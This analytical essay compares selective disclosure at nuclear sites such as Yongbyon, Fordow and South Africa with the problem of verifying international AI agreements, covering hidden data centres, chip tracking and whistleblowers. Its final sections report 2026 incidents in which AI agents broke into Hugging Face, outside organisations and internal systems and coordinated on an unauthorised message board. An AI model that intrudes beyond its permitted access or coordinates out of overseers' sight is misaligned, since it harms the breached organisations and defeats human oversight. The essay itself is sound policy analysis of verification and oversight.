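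Iran's plant at Natanz shows how much an inspection adds. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), inspectors made 31 unannounced visits there between March 2007 and November 2009. Using independently calibrated weighing equipment, they confirmed that Iran had fed 10,412 kg of UF6 into the cascades in a little under a year. It had taken out 814 kg of enriched product and 9,080 kg of tails and other material. The agency attributed the remaining 518 kg mainly to UF6 still in the plant's cold traps. At Yongbyon, Hecker was only told a capacity figure and briefly saw some screens.

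A display can still prove that something exists. After the 2010 tour, nobody could sensibly estimate that North Korea had fewer than about a thousand centrifuges, unless the casings were empty. But the tour set no upper limit, because the delegation would have seen the same thing through the windows whether North Korea had no other centrifuges or another 4,000 near Pyongyang.

### Why silence did not give the worst away

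Economists have an argument that would solve this problem if it applied. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose a seller has a closed crate that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 sound apples, with every number equally likely, and can open it for free. If the crate stays shut, buyers at first expect 50 sound apples, so every seller with more than 50 opens the crate. Buyers then realise that a shut crate holds 25 on average, so sellers with 26 to 50 open theirs too. This continues until only a seller with no sound apples has nothing to gain from opening the crate. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

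None of the conditions for unravelling held in North Korea's case in 2010. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that the sender must be able to prove any true claim without any disadvantage to itself, and that the audience must know what evidence the sender holds. If unravelling worked for enrichment plants, a government that wanted to reassure others and had no hidden plants would prove it, a government with one would prove that it had only one, and so on. Outsiders could then assume the worst about any government that kept quiet.

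Outsiders did not know whether there was a second plant to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem in companies, where managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price. In his model a manager may have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none. To put this in terms of apples, suppose that half of all sellers have lost the key to their crate. Some shut crates are now perfectly good ones, so buyers think less badly of them. Sellers who have a key open the crate only if it holds more than some number t, which satisfies

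$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100}}$$

The right-hand side is the average number of apples in a shut crate, counting both sellers who lost their keys and sellers who choose not to open theirs. The solution is about 41. Unravelling stops there, because a seller with fewer apples can keep the crate shut and pass for someone who lost the key. Similarly, if North Korea had a second plant, it could show only the first, just as it would if it had no other.

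*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists disclosure costs, alongside Dye's uncertainty, as a reason why unravelling fails. If opening a crate costs the seller ten apples, a seller with fewer than 20 keeps it shut. A state that opens a secret plant can risk far more, because foreign air forces learn where the plant is. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that senders may systematically disclose unfavourable news when the audience is unsure of their costs. In that model, the "cost" can even be a benefit. The Yongbyon hall was unfavourable news in one sense, since it showed that North Korea had broken its commitments, but North Korea had its own reasons to reveal it.

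The condition about proof is the hardest to meet, because "there is nothing else" is a claim about a whole country, and opening one building proves something only about that building. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a model in which the sender holds a number and can reveal any number up to it. Likewise, a state with 6,000 centrifuges can show 2,000, but no state can show more than it has. A display is therefore better at deterring people than at reassuring them, since it establishes the minimum number of machines a state has but not the maximum.

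*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a receiver who sees only the results that the sender discloses and cannot tell how many others there are. The paper distinguishes a "naive belief", formed by taking the disclosed results at face value, from the belief of someone who suspects that the sender has withheld some. Anyone who concluded from the 2010 tour that North Korea had only 2,000 centrifuges held the naive belief.

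### What the choice to show the hall revealed

A second calculation with invented numbers shows how little the decision to hold the tour could reveal about a secret plant. Let S mean that North Korea had a secret HEU plant, and D that it displayed its LEU hall. Bayes' theorem in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(\text{not } S \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid \text{not } S)}$$

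Suppose an analyst put the chance of a secret plant at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. If North Korea was 30% likely to show the LEU hall with a secret plant and 30% likely without one, the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the analyst should still say 40%.

The answer changes if having a secret plant affects the decision to show the LEU hall. A state with such a plant might be twice as likely to show the hall, to draw attention away from the other site, which would raise the 40% to 57%. It might instead be half as likely, for fear that any visit would lead to more questions, which would lower the 40% to 25%. Outsiders could not tell which was right because they did not know how North Korea's leaders thought.

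This may seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the hall raised the probability of an earlier test site from 50% to 91%. The two fit together because North Korea could show the hall only if it first had the hall and then chose to open it. The chance of each can depend on what else the country has:

$$P(D \mid S) = P(\text{has the hall} \mid S) \times P(\text{shows it} \mid \text{has the hall}, S)$$

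North Korea chose what to show, but it could not have shown 2,000 centrifuges without being able to make or buy them. The hall's size and the speed of its construction are evidence of that ability. North Korea would have been much more likely to have such a hall if it had already tested centrifuges at another site, but hardly more likely if it had a secret plant producing highly enriched uranium. The hall is therefore stronger evidence of an earlier test site than of a secret plant.

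The hall did affect beliefs about a secret plant indirectly, by showing how easily outsiders could miss one. The same 40% can serve as the analyst's estimate before considering that nobody has seen such a plant. If the analyst thinks satellites and spies would have had an 80% chance of finding it, the lack of sightings reduces the estimate to about 12%. Then the analyst learns that North Korea has built a large plant unnoticed inside Yongbyon, and lowers the chance of detection to 20%. The same lack of sightings now reduces the 40% only to 35%. The estimate has nearly tripled because the analyst has lost a reason to doubt that a second plant exists, although North Korea has disclosed nothing about one.

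### When states reveal and when they conceal

Political scientists have studied the same choice with military secrets. A secret weapon cannot deter an opponent, but revealing it may help the opponent find a way to defeat it. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with another, and when they doubt that the opponent can respond effectively.

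*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses examples from the Cold War. One is an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems. The United States kept it secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983 Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

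A state can also reveal part of a capability. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, that a government can show what a weapon does but withhold the technical data. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, notes a further advantage in *Selective Disclosure*, which is that rivals may spend money on defences based on an "incomplete grasp" of what they have seen.

By these standards, North Korea lost little by showing the Yongbyon hall. The technology was not unique, since Khan had sold machines of the same family to other countries. Foreign governments had already imposed sanctions, and Hecker wrote in his trip report that the plant did not fundamentally change the security calculations of the United States or its allies. The hosts also withheld the details that would have been most useful to an opponent, including how they made the rotors. North Korea would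 lose much more by showing a secret HEU plant, because the plant's best protection is that outsiders don't know where it is.

Green and Long's theory therefore predicts that a state with both plants would show the one at Yongbyon and hide the other. But a state with only the Yongbyon plant would have the same reasons to show it. The theory explains the tour well in either case, so it cannot help determine which is true.

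### What inspectors might see

If a display proves too little, the obvious remedy is inspection, but a state may have reasons to refuse inspectors even if it is keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this with a model of two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. The first state will keep to a deal only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

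In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ. S is the surplus the deal creates, and therefore the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

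Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive. But inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable or who in the army is unhappy. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would do better to use that information in an attack than to keep the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

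The conflict is worse when a site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman treat the production of bomb material as a relatively easy case, because reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few. North Korea was probably a harder one. If its missile industry made the centrifuges, as Albright suspected, an inspector tracing them to their factory would have had to walk through missile workshops. The North Korean government also controls the press and conceals much more than weapons, which in Coe and Vaynman's account makes any inspection riskier for the state that allows it.

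Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of how a refusal can mislead. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were still going. Coe and Vaynman say this judgement rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not seem surprising. Iraq had, after all, hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the presumption was wrong, and it contributed to a war. North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors calls for the same caution, because it would have had reason to refuse with or without a second plant.

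### Iran's letter about Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The site was Fordow, near Qom. Iran promised more information "in an appropriate and due time" (*UN nuclear watchdog seeking access to new Iranian fuel enrichment plant*, 2009). Four days later the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of building the plant in secret (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). Iran replied that the plant was not clandestine because it had already told the agency (Iran Watch, *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Iran knew it was about to be exposed and wanted to disclose the plant first.

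The inspection that followed, on 26 and 27 October, was much more thorough than the Yongbyon tour. IAEA inspectors examined every area of the plant, photographed the cascade piping and took environmental samples. They confirmed that Iran was building the plant for 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges, as the design information stated, and had not yet installed any centrifuges.

Even so, the IAEA told its board that Iran's declaration "reduces the level of confidence in the absence of other nuclear facilities". In the agency's view, Iran had been obliged since 2003 to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran said the project began in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Throughout this later period, inspectors were checking Natanz thoroughly and finding the declared material in order.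 They could establish from this work that Iran's statements about Natanz were correct, but not that Iran had left out Fordow.

The agency then asked to meet the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings, so that it could check when the project began and what it was for. Iran stated that it had no other undeclared plants under construction or in operation. The agency wrote back to ask whether Iran had decided to build any.

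Iran's explanation for the Fordow plant supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. Iran said that Natanz was under threat of military attack and that Fordow would allow enrichment to continue if an attack came. The owner of a plant built to survive bombing has a reason to keep its location secret, whatever the plant produces.

### South Africa's admission

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, it signed a safeguards agreement that September and gave the IAEA a first declaration of its nuclear sites and material. The IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to check whether the inventory was complete. Inspectors soon suspected that South Africa had once run a weapons programme, because it held a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and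 later dismantled them.

Like Iran's letter, De Klerk's announcement came after outsiders had become suspicious. South Africa had kept quiet for similar reasons. Waldo Stumpf, the head of its Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq. But by 1993 the weapons no longer existed, so inspectors could not expose anything South Africa still relied on for its defence. It therefore had less to lose from openness than Iran or North Korea.

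Inspectors' checks before and after the admission made it convincing. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by two serving IAEA officials and a former one, describes how inspectors worked out the kind and quantity of nuclear material the country had, partly from its historical accounts. This was a big job because South Africa's nuclear industry was large, and it depended on the authorities giving access to closed plants and old operating records. According to the paper, de Klerk's speech complicated the task further because inspectors now had to deal with the history of a weapons programme as well as the existing material.

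Old records are useful because a plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235. Suppose, with invented figures, that records show an enrichment plant received 100 tonnes of natural uranium, and that its tails contain 0.27% uranium-235. The plant should have produced about 491 kg of 90% HEU. If the owner declares only 400 kg, inspectors know to ask about the rest. But if the tails actually contained 0.30%, the expected output drops to about 458 kg. An error of 0.03 percentage points in the tails figure could therefore hide 33 kg, more than the 25 kg that 38 North allows for a bomb. Inspectors have to sample the tails themselves, and even then they can only estimate the output within a range.

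### From one site to a whole programme

Fordow and South Africa suggest that a disclosure can help show whether the owner has revealed everything only if the owner then states that there is nothing else and inspectors have evidence from other sources. Without that statement, a later discovery would not show that the owner lied. The other evidence can include satellite images, suppliers' invoices and information from other governments. At Fordow, inspectors had all of these except the invoices, so they could challenge Iran's dates.

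The best way to put an upper limit on what a state has not shown is to count something every enrichment plant needs, which in North Korea's case could be rotors. Suppose inspectors found the rotor factory and established that it had made 5,000 rotors, of which 2,000 were at Yongbyon and 400 had broken. They would then know to look for the other 2,600. The UF6 plant would provide a separate check, since a second enrichment plant would need its own supply of gas. To hide a second plant, North Korea would have to forge factory records that also matched the steel it had bought and the UF6 it had made. In 2010 the hosts showed their visitors neither the rotor factory nor the UF6 plant.

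Records can also reveal more than their owner intended. The plutonium records that North Korea provided in 2008 carried particles of HEU. Documents and samples are therefore valuable to inspectors, and a state with something to hide has good reason to offer a tour instead.

Inspectors also need the right to visit places the owner has not declared. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a safeguards agreement, gives them more information and wider access. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American government laboratory, traces the protocol to the agency's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea in the 1990s. Iran was not applying the protocol in 2009, and the agency warned that it could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared activities unless Iran applied it and answered the agency's other questions.

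None of this produces certainty, and how much certainty a deal needs depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less if the state is allowed many. A hidden plant of 1,000 centrifuges would ruin an agreement on complete disarmament but might be tolerable under one that only slowed the growth of a large arsenal.

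### Whether rewards invite more partial disclosure

Critics of deals over displayed sites reasonably worry that a state that gets aid or talks for revealing one prohibited plant may reveal the next one in the same way, or even build plants in order to trade them. But if a state expects the same penalty whether it comes forward or is caught, it may as well stay quiet and hope to avoid detection.

Suppose a state faces a penalty of 100 if others find a secret plant and 20 if it comes forward. It has two plants, one with an 80% chance of being found and one with a 10% chance. The expected penalty for hiding the first is 80, so the state reveals it. The expected penalty for hiding the second is only 10, so the state keeps it secret. Even a policy that never rewards anyone can therefore produce a partial disclosure, in which the state reveals the plant that others would probably have found anyway,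 a pattern that Fordow fits.

Other governments can give the state more reason to reveal the second plant by making leniency conditional. If they restore the full penalty for the first plant when they discover the second, the expected penalty for hiding the second rises from 10 to 18, still slightly below the 20 for revealing it. If they also raise the chance of finding it from 10% to 15%, the expected penalty becomes 27, and the state does better to reveal both. Conditional leniency therefore works only if other governments have a real ability to find hidden sites. They must also be able to punish the state further, which is doubtful if they have already imposed most of the sanctions they can agree on.

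Governments can avoid much of the problem by offering concessions for something other than the disclosure. The food aid in the Leap Day understanding, for example, was for a freeze and inspections, not for having shown Hecker the hall. A freeze at a known plant is worth less as the hidden share of the programme grows, so governments should offer less for it unless the state also provides the records and access that would show how large that share is.

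## Selective self-disclosure in the verification of AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and others have studied how governments could check compliance. No such agreement is in force. The drafts rely heavily on declarations, but a state can tell the truth about every site it lists and still leave one off, as inspectors found at Fordow.

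### What a party would declare

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together in a data centre for weeks or months. The product is a file of numbers called the model's weights. A party to an agreement might have to declare:

- its data centres, with their locations, power supply and number of chips
- its chips, wherever they are, with their owners
- each training run above a set size, measured in arithmetical operations
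- its most capable models, including any that a company uses only internally

If a state accurately declares three data centres with 60,000 chips but has another 10,000 in a fourth building, its declaration is correct but incomplete. An internal model is even easier to leave out, because it doesn't need its own building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task along the same line. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a state trained its models as it claims and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they must account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do both with six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips,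 devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume developers will be able to spread a training run over several sites with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

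### How small a site could escape notice

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals and conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Two of the eight proposals contain none of the measures they class as detecting hidden capacity.

A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but the cooling equipment would stand out there, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

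The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s is based on this one analysis. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

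How much a missed site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Another draft sets its ban at 10²⁵ and two others at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. On those assumptions, a hidden site would reach each limit in the following times:

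| Hidden site | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Under the highest limit, a state could not gain much from a site small enough for satellites to miss, unless it linked many such sites. Under the lowest limit, it could break the agreement with one shipping container in less than a year. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin at 16 H100s. But a high limit is unlikely to stay adequate, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

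Electricity records can show a steady load of 10 megawatts but not what causes it. Cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has 137 known, use power in a similar way to data centres, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit most of the first group within a few years, but not most of the second.

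### Counting chips from the factory

Counting rotors at the factory would have been the best way to set an upper bound on North Korea's hidden enrichment. AI chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre, a party could equip a hidden site only with chips made before the agreement or stolen in transit.

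Outsiders know much more about who owns the existing stock of AI chips than where it is. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It traced only 15% to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Of the chips it did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

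That gives a rough upper limit on what a hidden programme could contain, which nobody had for North Korea's centrifuges in 2010. But the limit is high. If each missing chip were as powerful as an H100, a million would equip a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Even an inventory accurate to 1% could leave 200,000 chips uncounted, enough for twenty such sites.

Analysts can reduce the gap by combining satellite images, permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on what companies publish and recommends images as an independent check. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought such remote methods could find large sites but would do badly against determined concealment. They considered on-site inspections more reliable,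 but these require the state's consent.

### People who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and researchers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods that states could introduce soonest, because they need little new technology, but say it is unclear how effective either would be. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

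As a hypothetical example, if each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, while a site known to 30 has a 26% chance. So insiders are least likely to expose small sites, which satellites are also likely to miss. Assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure, because a government that picks loyal staff and threatens their families makes all of them less likely to report. North Korea rebuilt Building 4 over nineteen months, and no worker's account of it reached the public.

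Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that states would sign a strict agreement only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of those people would then be willing to report violations. This is plausible where engineers share the worry and can speak safely, but much less so elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels and sting operations in which officials pretend to recruit researchers for a covert project. Restrictions on research are even harder to verify, because research on new methods needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

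### How far the comparison with Yongbyon holds

Writers on AI verification often draw on nuclear history, but mostly on episodes other than the 2010 hall. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's request in the 1990s for a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) discusses the 1992 joint declaration and the Agreed Framework, and includes an article on Kangson among its references. Neither work uses the 2010 hall as a test case for AI, so a comparison with it is only an analogy.

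In some respects, hidden AI sites should be easier to find than centrifuge plants. North Korea could copy a 1970s centrifuge design in its own workshops, but no country can yet make frontier chips in a secret factory. Large data centres also give off far more heat than centrifuge plants. The building Hecker visited covers about 1,800 square metres, and 10,000 H100s would need about 2,000. If it had held that many chips, it would have needed cooling equipment to shed 10 megawatts of heat, which a satellite analyst would probably have noticed.

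Other differences make AI work easier to hide than enrichment. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Copying a model's weights leaves the original where inspectors expect it, whereas moving enriched uranium to a secret plant reduces the amount at the declared one. The state can then run the copy or train it further on other chips. If training over several sites becomes efficient, no single building has to be large.

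A hall of servers is also no easier to interpret by eye than a hall of centrifuges. Hecker could not tell from the casings whether the rotors were turning. A visitor walking past racks of chips can tell from the fan noise and heat that the machines are working, but not whether they are forecasting the weather or training a banned model.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare the total with the declared work, much like weighing uranium in and out of a plant. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 10.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operator declares work totalling 8 × 10²⁴, then 2.4 × 10²⁴ are unaccounted for, more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. But if the chips actually ran at 35%, the gap falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴. An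 operator could therefore hide a banned run by understating the efficiency of its declared work. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the problems that still need research.

Baker concludes from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those arms control has already managed. The record he describes supports this conclusion better for declared sites than for hidden ones. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. It has no comparable procedure for undeclared sites and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker thinks it could not replace. Under the older safeguards agreements, inspectors failed to notice secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

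The Additional Protocol has had no known major failure of that kind, but states have hardly tested it. Even with the protocol's wider access, the IAEA was slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it had still not finished evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

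AI companies had several serious accidents in 2026, mostly involving agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. No treaty covered these incidents, so the companies that disclosed them were neither complying with an agreement nor admitting they had broken one. But their disclosures show what outsiders learn when the party with the information decides how much to release.

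In the best-known case, the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, was the first to disclose, reporting on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed an intrusion in September, after a press report. OpenAI learned in August about access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and told Australia on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

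As the victim of the break-in, Hugging Face had its own records and its own reasons to go public, but when an accident stays inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's agents had been getting into other systems for two months before anyone understood what they were doing, and they also got into a cluster of computers at OpenAI itself, which Hugging Face could not have reported.

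OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. If an agreement had required companies to declare only the models they sell, OpenAI could have made a complete declaration without mentioning the prototype.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research; both organisations are non-profits. Before the review, people had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigators found about 700, and that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

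The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and restricted the researchers to the single week of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. That is good evidence that OpenAI did not tamper with the account of that week, but it cannot cover the rest of the two months, for which the public has OpenAI's own, less detailed report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters were still undisclosed after both reports came out.

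METR's researchers were in a much better position than Hecker's delegation. They had days instead of hours and could examine how the agents had reasoned and worked together, while Hecker had no time to read the screens he saw. But METR's researchers were also guests, and OpenAI chose which week they could examine.

Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unreported. In May 2026, METR published a review for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and much confidential information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That number is a minimum, like the number of centrifuges in a hall that the owner opens to visitors. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman, said he believed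 the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, but added, "I can't know for sure because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary."

### Remedies and the gaps they would close

Most of the proposed remedies exist in some form in arms control or other regulated industries. Each addresses a different way a disclosure can fall short.

| Remedy | Gap it would close | What it could still miss |
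|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | A company knows and keeps quiet | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Random inspections | Violations at declared sites between planned visits | Undeclared sites |
| Challenge inspections | A suspected site is missing from the declaration | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, and investigations limited to a few days | Work that the company keeps away from them |
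| Audits of chips and training runs | False or inconsistent records | Chips that never entered the records |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Only insiders know | Small or very loyal teams |

A duty to report is the simplest of these to write into law. Subramanyam wants one and has backed the FRONTIER Act. He has also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. A reporting duty needs a deadline, as OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case suggests. It also needs to define incidents to include accidents inside a company, where no victim will come forward.

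Random inspections would work well for declared data centres. Inspectors who made 300 visits a year to 1,325 large sites would have a 23% chance of reaching any particular site each year, and an operator who expected to run a banned project for several years would have to take that seriously. With 30,000 smaller sites the chance falls to 1%, and a hidden site might not be among the 30,000. To find hidden sites, inspectors need a tip and the right to act on it, which is why six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. A state may refuse these inspections for fear that inspectors will learn its other secrets, which is a serious worry in a building that holds valuable model weights. Some of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe would reduce this risk by letting inspectors check the work without seeing the models or data.

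Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access can often make up for technology that is not ready yet. Embedded evaluators, who would work permanently inside a company, are one way to provide that access. They would already be there when an incident happened and would not have to negotiate which week to study. METR has asked for something similar in serious cases. Companies would log every incident, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. This would help most with identifying causes, because a company's own staff may be reluctant to trace an incident back to their training methods. Evaluators who relied on the company for access and pay might also become reluctant, so somebody else should probably appoint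 them.

Audits would test whether chip records, power use and declared training runs agree. They have the same weakness as the inspections at Natanz, which were thorough but did not reveal Fordow. Only whistleblower protection, among the remedies in the table, can bring in information about a site or incident that outsiders had no reason to suspect. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such reports confidential and narrow in scope, partly to avoid leaking trade secrets.

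Even with all of these in place, there are good reasons to allow voluntary disclosure. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 came from companies that cooperated. If every admission led to the full penalty, a company would have less reason to search its own records, and could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents. A legal definition will also miss some new kinds of accident, which companies will often be the first to notice.

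If a regulator offered only leniency, companies would mostly disclose incidents that others were about to expose anyway, as with secret enrichment plants. The regulator would also have to restore the full penalty if an auditor or whistleblower later found something the company had left out.

Voluntary arrangements can also lead to stricter ones. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards, for example, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's declared nuclear facilities. For AI, he recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly once they have the political will.
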